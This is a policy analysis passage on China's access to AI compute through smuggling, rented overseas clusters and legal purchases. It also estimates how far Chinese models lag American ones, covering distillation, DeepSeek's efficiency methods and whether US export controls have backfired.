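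Prices are better evidence. Servers that went to China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion for the year, although the customs category also includes ordinary servers. At the Supermicro prices, $11 billion would buy up to 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding those to Epoch AI's 660,000 for the previous two years gives about 1.3 million, which is consistent with 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis thinks even more chips reach China from the United States itself.

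### Megaspeed and the missing chips

Megaspeed, the other large case, is harder to interpret. The Singapore company rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 missing processors

Most of the missing processors seem to be Blackwells, so Epoch AI counts them as 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may be in China, but a gap between two inventories does not prove it, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found are not smuggled, but they add to China's supply wherever Chinese customers rent them.

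The affair has also raised doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) summarises press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the story had become public. If officials were slow to pursue one of the largest suspected cases, they may well have missed many smaller ones, which would make the higher estimates more likely.

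In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements and explains why Nvidia's accounts were a poor guide to where its chips went. In the 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Companies often have good reasons to centralise invoicing, but the practice makes diverted chips harder to spot.

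### Computing power rented abroad

Renting was probably China's largest foreign source of computing power in 2025, but the amount is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected projects and allowed for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

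King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100-equivalents and could in theory rent about 9 million. She thinks the true number is close to the lower limit, which is based on deals that journalists have reported. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China or to companies that don't rent them out left 16 million, and subtracting those used by the leading American AI developers or otherwise unavailable for rent left about 9 million.

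The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American providers and got no answer.

Distance hardly matters for training large models, as with China's own data centres in the west of the country. ChinaTalk's doubts about how useful rented chips are for training, which rest on the delay in sending data to and from China, are therefore unconvincing. China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger problem, as a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out. Rented chips tend to be newer than the ones Chinese companies can legally buy, so they may be especially valuable for training.

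Chinese companies have also bought chips for their own data centres abroad. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some apparently treated their foreign subsidiaries as free to buy chips without a licence. A supply-chain source told Reuters that they obtained hundreds of thousands of chips this way (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). BIS's May 2026 guidance did not require operators to switch these chips off.

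### What the November rule has already stopped

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, forecast rapid growth in rentals. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site, gives its figures:

| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million |
| All compute available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

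The forecast came before BIS restricted remote access on 19 November, and it now looks too high. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

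The rule mostly affects future supply. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence, so much of the existing computing power is probably still in use. If the rule stopped all growth in rentals but left existing ones alone, IFP's total for 2027 would fall from 8.8 million to 7 million. If it ended existing rentals too, the total would be 6 million. Both calculations assume that Chinese companies find no replacement. These companies could rent chips inside the United States, which the rule does not cover, or turn to smugglers, who may find it easier to buy chips if operators sell in a hurry.

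### Adding up the supply

China's total can be added up one source at a time from ChinaTalk's figures. The percentages below are shares of about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide plus the output of the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

| What the total includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally, and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| The above and chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
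| The above and smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The above and compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The most quoted figure, explained in the first row, is Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, but leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. It is a reasonable estimate of recorded ownership, but Chinese developers could use well over twice as much.

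The third row covers all computing power inside China. Epoch AI has estimated this separately, using customs records and the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's higher one also brings the third row to 10%.

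China has about 18% of the world's chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), but a smaller share of the world's computing power. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Two other estimates provide a check on ChinaTalk's total. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese government said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.82 million in the third row. ChinaTalk's total is still uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

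IFP's 4.6 million for 2026 is plausible as a continuation of this. Adding Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 0.9 million and up to 0.6 million smuggled through Southeast Asia gives

2.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 4.3 million

before counting the smaller Chinese chipmakers or any H200s.

### Why the published ratios differ

The Johor cluster shows why people can agree about the chips and still disagree about the compute gap. An American company operates it in Malaysia, and a Chinese company uses it. It may count as American when people compare companies by headquarters, as Chinese when they compare what developers can use, and as neither when they compare locations.

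| Comparison | US share | Chinese share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that each country's companies own | at least 71% | 5.8% | more than 12 to 1 |
| Chips located in each country | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Chips located in the US and chips that Chinese companies can use | 72% | 14% | about 5 to 1 |

The 71% is the share owned by five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The shares cover slightly different periods, so the ratios are approximate. China's total is also uncertain, and over ChinaTalk's full range the last ratio could be anywhere between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1.

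Most published national ratios are between these extremes. Rhodium Group compares compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, as in the last row, and expects a gap of 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027. IFP's December 2026 report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, puts the national gap at about 8 to 1. Parrack uses 9 to 1. IFP's October forecast gave the United States a 16-to-1 advantage, but that figure covers only compute for training, not all uses of each country's chips.

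National totals help estimate how much AI a country can run across its economy. For frontier models, the compute a single developer can bring together matters more. IFP puts the gap between the top five developers in each country at 10 to 1, wider than its national figure. Parrack's estimate for one leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart is only 3.5 to 1. Comparisons between developers are less certain than those between countries, because outsiders know less about how companies divide up their compute than about how many chips Nvidia sells.

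### How much the gap could widen

Rhodium Group estimates that the compute gap between the United States and China in 2027 would double, from 6:1 to 12:1, if Washington effectively stopped smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Since these measures would do little to change how much compute is in the United States, the estimate implies that Chinese firms would have about half as much as they otherwise would.

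The gap in 2030 would depend mainly on how fast China's own chip production grows. With strict enforcement, Rhodium Group expects a gap of 17 to 1 if production grows slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud providers, the gap would be 5 to 1 with slow growth and 3 to 1 with fast growth.

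## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and how do they stay close with less computing power?

In December 2026 the best Chinese models were about three months behind the best public American ones on a general index of AI ability. They were four to seven months behind at hacking, and perhaps further behind on tests with unpublished questions. These lags are short for developers with somewhere between a fifth and a twelfth of the compute, mainly because AI improves so quickly that even a large shortage of compute need not put a developer much more than a year behind. Chinese developers shorten the lag further by using published methods, efficient designs and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, however, several of them reported delays.

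### How analysts count the months

To measure how far Chinese models lag, analysts score a Chinese model and look up when an American model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

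On this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release. It also depends on what counts as a release. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot started selling access to the model on 23 October, and counting from then gives a lag of only 52 days.

Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The result is still a rough measure of China's lag because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed, China's true lag would be shorter.

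On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones since January 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Tests of particular skills show longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measures how well models can attack computer systems. The Chinese models it covers are Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes Epoch AI's test of the newer GLM-5.3 on a separate cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual reasoning test, in which models answer questions about 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

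| Source | What it tests | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture photos | about 7 months |

Chinese models' lag in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi was therefore 4 to 5 months behind when it first went on sale, and AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July.

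On general ability the lag has hardly moved. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws they corrected and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

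### Public tests and unreleased models

Public benchmarks can make Chinese models look closer to American models than they are. Anyone can read the questions, so some end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Developers also tune their models for the tests that customers look at. Both can raise scores without helping a model much with problems it has never seen.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* tried to measure the effect using about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the nine public benchmarks, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions only the testers have. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference, because the private tests may also cover harder or less familiar skills, and 17 benchmarks is a small sample. But if the result still holds for late-2026 models,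 the three-month figure is far too low.

The choice of index matters too. Kimi K3.1 Pro only equalled a two-month-old American model on one Artificial Analysis index, but on another, in October, it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (all 53).

Comparing models over several years is also difficult because a test can no longer show a gap once every good model passes it. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each.

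All of these measures count from the date an American model becomes public. Raschka notes that the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, selected organisations were already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the June models that AISI and Raschka use as reference points. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they probably have less reason to delay release because they have fewer chips and more rivals close behind. If American companies typically hold their best models for two months longer than Chinese companies do, a lag of three months between public releases means a lag of five months in capability.

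### Why a large compute gap need not mean a long lag

"Effective compute" combines hardware and methods. A developer that doubles its chips has twice the effective compute, and so does one that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year and the follower always has 1/R of it. The follower then has today what the leader had L years ago, when

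g^L = R

so that

L = ln R ÷ ln g

The two growth estimates given earlier produce a value for g. They are 4.2-fold a year for the compute in a frontier training run and 2.8-fold for better methods (Epoch AI's eight-month halving time):

g ≈ 4.2 × 2.8 ≈ 12

With R = 8, the national gap estimated by the Institute for Progress (IFP), the lag is

ln 8 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.84 years

or ten months. An eightfold disadvantage in computing power is thus less than a year's progress.

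The value of g is uncertain. If the halving time is between 5 and 14 months, the lag for R = 8 is between 8 and 12 months. Training runs also cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs slowed to that rate, g would fall to about 7 and every lag would lengthen.

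| Compute ratio (R) | What it describes | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | One leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5 | Chips in the US and all chips Chinese companies can use | 8 months | 10 months |
| 8 | IFP's national gap | 10 months | 13 months |
| 12 | Chips that each country's companies own | 12 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that effective compute determines how good a model is, that both sides learn of new methods at the same time, that they devote the same share of their chips to training, and that R stays constant. None of these is exactly true, but the formula is still a useful check on the measured lags. A ratio of 5 to 8 gives a lag of 8 to 10 months, which matches the lag on private tests, so compute alone could explain it. The lag of three or four months on general indexes would require a ratio of only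 about 2, which is lower than any published estimate. Either those indexes overstate how good Chinese models are, or Chinese developers benefit from something that chip counts don't measure.

The formula also shows that the lag in months is an imperfect measure of the gap in ability. If AI progress speeds up and R stays the same, the lag shrinks even though Chinese models are as far below American ones in ability as before.

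### Methods that spread

Chinese and American developers each learn much of what the other side discovers. They read papers and study rivals' models, and according to *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, firms also hire each other's staff and ask them how things were done. The essay defends the forecast that China will lag by three to six months through 2028.

Even slow leaks of new methods would keep the follower fairly close. If Chinese developers learned each method six months late, then with Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, their training would be about 1.7 times less efficient than the leaders'. With g at 12, that would add only two and a half months to the lag.

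The essay also argues that China cannot make up for its shortage of chips with more researchers, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so the essay concludes that having two to four times as much talent as the United States "barely even registers". That seems too dismissive, because if the relationship follows a power law, the same figures imply that four times the talent would nearly double the speed of research. But it is far from clear that China has such an advantage, since American companies recruit from all over the world.

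### How DeepSeek economises

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese developer getting strong results from limited computing power. It trained V3, the model behind R1, on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips that Nvidia made for China after the 2022 export controls. DeepSeek published its methods in December 2024.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

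To compensate for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek also limited how many servers could work on each token and had chips calculate and exchange data at the same time.

Another of DeepSeek's methods saves memory when people use the model. To write a reply, a language model stores data on every earlier token and rereads it for each new one. DeepSeek introduced a way to compress this data in V2, and reported that the data took up 93% less memory than in one of its older models. This matters most in decode, the stage when the model generates its reply token by token.

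DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 400 for each active parameter. That is roughly 20 times the ratio that researchers in 2022 considered best for a given training budget. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent open-weight models exceeded that ratio by the same factor. Training a small model for longer takes more computing power at the start, but each later answer takes less, which suits a company with few chips and many users.

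DeepSeek put the final training at about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people found this hard to believe, but it fits the standard formula for training compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. That rate is ordinary, so the low cost doesn't imply that DeepSeek was hiding a second cluster.

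AI Futures Project contrasts the $6 million cost given in early reports with a later estimate of $1.6 billion, which it calls the real cost. But the $6 million is the rental price of one training run, and DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A figure in the billions only makes sense as the cost of all the company's hardware. The essay is still right that DeepSeek relied on many chips it had bought before the controls tightened.

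American companies can also use the methods DeepSeek published, so those methods don't change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. A method shortens China's lag only if a Chinese developer keeps it secret or if it helps weak chips more than strong ones. DeepSeek's way of working around slow connections is of the second kind, because a company with unrestricted chips has much less need for it.

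Other Chinese developers are looking for similar savings. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November 2026, starts from an earlier 750-billion-parameter model. The company credits changes to the design with bringing it level with models of two to three trillion parameters.

### Putting more of the chips into one model

National totals matter less if one country divides its chips among more projects than the other. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and eventually puts 10% of the world's compute into a single national project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and the formula gives a lag of two to three months.

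China had shown little sign of such pooling by late 2026, so pooling cannot explain why its models are close now. But Chinese developers can use a larger share of their own compute for the models they release. According to Denain and Wu's figures, given earlier, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only about 15 times as much on final training runs. With g at 12, that difference is worth about four months. However, using a larger share for final training leaves less compute for experiments, and Z.ai's spending shows little sign of this approach.

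### Distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A developer sends the teacher thousands or millions of questions, throws away the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. This saves the large amount of compute the student would need to find good solutions by trial and error. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

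Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

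These projects were published openly, and most were meant to improve smaller models. They show that distillation is routine in China, but they reveal little about how much distillation contributed to Kimi or DeepSeek's main models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common worldwide and is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, and American officials say that some of the collection of outputs could amount to intellectual property theft.

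Chinese officials had already heard this complaint in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they do not tell companies to distil American models.

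The same US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic also said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Everyone in this argument has an interest in the answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle it.

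Some new evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. The model has about three trillion parameters, and one person familiar with it blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Companies probably wouldn't go to this trouble if distillation had little value. But a delay of a few months to one model, with other causes involved, is far from enough to show that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close.

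With a compute ratio of 3.5 to 8 and g at 12, the lag formula gives a rough estimate that Chinese models should be 6 to 10 months behind, but the general indexes put them 3 or 4 months behind. Distillation could account for at most the difference of about 2 to 7 months, minus whatever is due to other advantages or inflated public test scores. On private tests, there may be no difference to explain. Distillation may help more with familiar kinds of questions than with new ones, but there is too little data to tell.

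Distillation also involves a delay, because a student model cannot start learning from a teacher until the teacher is available, and collecting the teacher's answers and training on them takes time. It therefore works well for staying close behind the leading models but poorly for overtaking them.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post, separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If the United States slowed down and its models stopped improving, a developer that had stayed three months behind by copying them would soon have nothing new to copy, and could then take much longer than three months to catch up. The post argues that distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly matters a lot and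 is relatively easy to prevent.

### What Chinese developers say about their chips

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek grew out of a successful hedge fund, so money may be more of a problem for start-ups that have to raise it from investors.

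The complaints became more specific in November 2026, after BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the restrictions could push its launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

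Among the bigger companies, Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg broadcast. Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Statements to investors deserve some weight because a listed company gains little by admitting that its products will be late, but it may prefer to blame Washington for delays that have other causes.

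Longer intervals between releases would lengthen the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot's next model comes six months later, the company's lag will reach about eight months just before that release, or about 14 months if the wait is a year. Releases by DeepSeek, Alibaba and others should keep China's overall lag well below this, unless all of them slow down together.

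Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a Tom's Hardware analysis of 27 November, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That is plausible but probably towards the high end. Much stricter controls could double the compute gap, by Rhodium Group's estimate. With g at 12, each doubling of the gap adds

ln 2 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.28 years

or a little over three months. Starting from the three or four months on general indexes, that gives six or seven. Reaching nine would take something more, such as much less distillation or several missed releases. The full effect would also take time to appear, because models released in early 2027 will come largely from training that was under way before the new rule.

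Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, also thinks the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips. She expects Z.ai and Moonshot to be under the most pressure, and thinks DeepSeek may do better because of its efficient designs and its experience with Huawei's chips. In her view, Chinese chips can handle some inference, but training a frontier model still takes the most advanced processors. Alibaba says it will train its next generation of models on chips made in China, which will test that view.

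## Have the chip controls slowed China or hastened its self-reliance?

The controls have probably both slowed China and hastened its self-reliance. They have set Chinese chipmaking back by years and may have deprived Chinese developers of more than a third of the computing power they could otherwise have had, though the delay to Chinese models looks closer to a few months. They have also brought Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer Nvidia. But Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and it is hard to tell how much of the recent progress would have happened without the controls.

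### The missing comparison

Every verdict on the controls depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Comparing China in 2026 with China in 2022 doesn't show their effect. Huawei makes many more AI chips than it did in 2022, but so does Nvidia, and Huawei might have made more or fewer without the controls.

The answer also depends on which controls are being judged. The US campaign to keep EUV machines out of China began in 2018, four years before the restrictions on AI chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists three aims of the later controls: to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing, to stop China from making its own high-end chips, and to stop it from developing its own chipmaking equipment. A policy could easily achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

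### Chipmaking

The controls on chipmaking tools have had the clearest effect. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale, and would probably have bought many more. With state money, SMIC could then have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. China's memory makers would also have had better tools. Western companies might have invested less, expecting Chinese competition to push prices down.

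The first step of this argument is solid, but the later ones are less certain. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC badly, so the machines alone would not have guaranteed SMIC second place. But with EUV machines, China would almost certainly be making denser chips, and more of them.

The drop in Chinese chip output in 2022 is weak evidence of the controls' effect. CSIS notes that output fell by 9.8% that year, the first drop in several years. But the main controls only began in October, so they cannot explain much of the fall over the full year.

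### Computing power and its cost

AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. It doesn't show how it reached the figure. If it is right, a company with a fixed budget gets

1 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.63

or 37% less computing power than it otherwise would.

Chip prices offer a rough check. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, arithmetic costs 2.5 times as much on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as on Nvidia's B300 ($20 versus about $8 for each trillion 8-bit operations per second), while memory bandwidth costs about the same. Chinese companies use a mix of Huawei chips, legal and smuggled Nvidia chips, and rented ones, so an average penalty of 60% is plausible. AI Futures Project expects the penalty to grow as Huawei comes to depend on Chinese factories and memory.

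A price doesn't capture the chips that companies cannot get at all. By January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Counting each as one H100-equivalent gives a second way to guess at what Chinese developers, who had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have had without controls:

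from the cost estimate: 2.8 × 1.6 ≈ 4.5 million

from the orders: 2.8 + 2 = 4.8 million

Either total would have narrowed the gap with the United States from about fivefold to about threefold. The totals agree partly by luck, since buyers tend to order more than they need when chips are scarce, and Chinese companies might have spent more if their money had bought better chips. But both suggest that the United States would have had a large lead in computing power even without controls, because its companies spend far more on AI chips, about four times as much in 2025 according to reports cited by AI Futures Project.

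### Models

The effect on models is harder to see. By the formula given earlier for how a compute gap turns into a lag, a 1.6-fold penalty accounts for

ln 1.6 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.19 years

or a little over two months. With slower growth in effective compute it would be about three. Different tests of the same models disagree by more than that, so benchmarks could easily miss it. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, which is what one would expect to find if the effect were this small.

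For a while the controls seemed to hurt Chinese companies more in serving users than in training models. DeepSeek had to restrict access after releasing R1 in 2025, presumably for lack of chips. Z.ai later capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level, according to Asia Society. But by November 2026 a Tencent executive, James Mitchell, was saying that the company could run its models very effectively on a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips, according to *腾讯Q3财报电话会* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's earnings call. Tencent expected delays in training instead.

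### Why supporters blame the loopholes

Smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of Chinese developers' computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest came from legal chips like the H20. Supporters of the controls therefore argue that the policy is sound and that Chinese models are close to American ones because enforcement has been weak. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes one expert who thinks that the US could nearly eliminate smuggling by checking where chips are, and that the controls heavily burden China even now.

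The November 2026 rule on remote access was the first serious attempt to close the largest gap in the controls, and Chinese companies reacted at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "It sets everyone back in China" (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Tencent is withdrawing from some contracts for computing power that it had already paid for. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 (TMTPost, *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*). Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance.

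Chinese chips cannot fill the gap quickly. Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects start-ups like Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from their rivals.

Tencent's warning should be fairly easy to check. The company released a preview or full version of its Hunyuan model in late April, July, late August and early November 2026, about one every two months. If the next release takes much longer, the rule will be a likely cause, though not the only possible one.

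### The argument that controls backfire

Critics say the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Officials had pressed them to do so for decades, but they mostly refused because foreign chips were better. Now Washington might cut off their foreign supply at any time, and the orders they place at home help Chinese chipmakers improve. CSIS thinks the controls may be achieving what Chinese industrial policy could not. It cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies would supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026, up from the 41% that IDC reported for 2025.

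Software may matter even more in the long run. Each developer that publishes its code for Huawei's chips, as DeepSeek has, makes it easier for others to switch from Nvidia. Nvidia's own software platform, CUDA, became dominant in much the same way. If most Chinese developers end up on a rival platform, Nvidia could lose them permanently, and later perhaps customers in other countries.

The debate also covers the cost to American companies. In the law journal article *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, Steinfeld (2025) calls US policy "actively counterproductive" and warns that it could devastate the American chip industry. Nvidia, at least, has not been devastated. A million H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion. In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion of newer chips through 2027 and still not meet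 demand. While supply is short, Nvidia can sell other customers most of what it doesn't sell to China. American toolmakers are more exposed. Many told CSIS that their sales in China were still rising, but much more slowly than they would if Chinese factories were not replacing American equipment.

The backfire argument applies much better to controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking tools. A ban on finished chips sends Chinese buyers to Huawei, but a ban on the best tools limits what Huawei can sell them. According to AI Frontiers, the tool controls have therefore kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines, Huawei might have taken much of the Chinese market from Nvidia even if Washington had not restricted chip sales.

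### Acceleration or continuation?

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours well-targeted controls, calls the backfire argument a myth because China's chip drive began in 2014. So the controls did not start the drive, but they could still have sped it up.

State funding is consistent with either view. The Big Fund's three rounds raised 139, 200 and 344 billion yuan. If the third had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have been

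200 × (200 ÷ 139) ≈ 288 billion yuan

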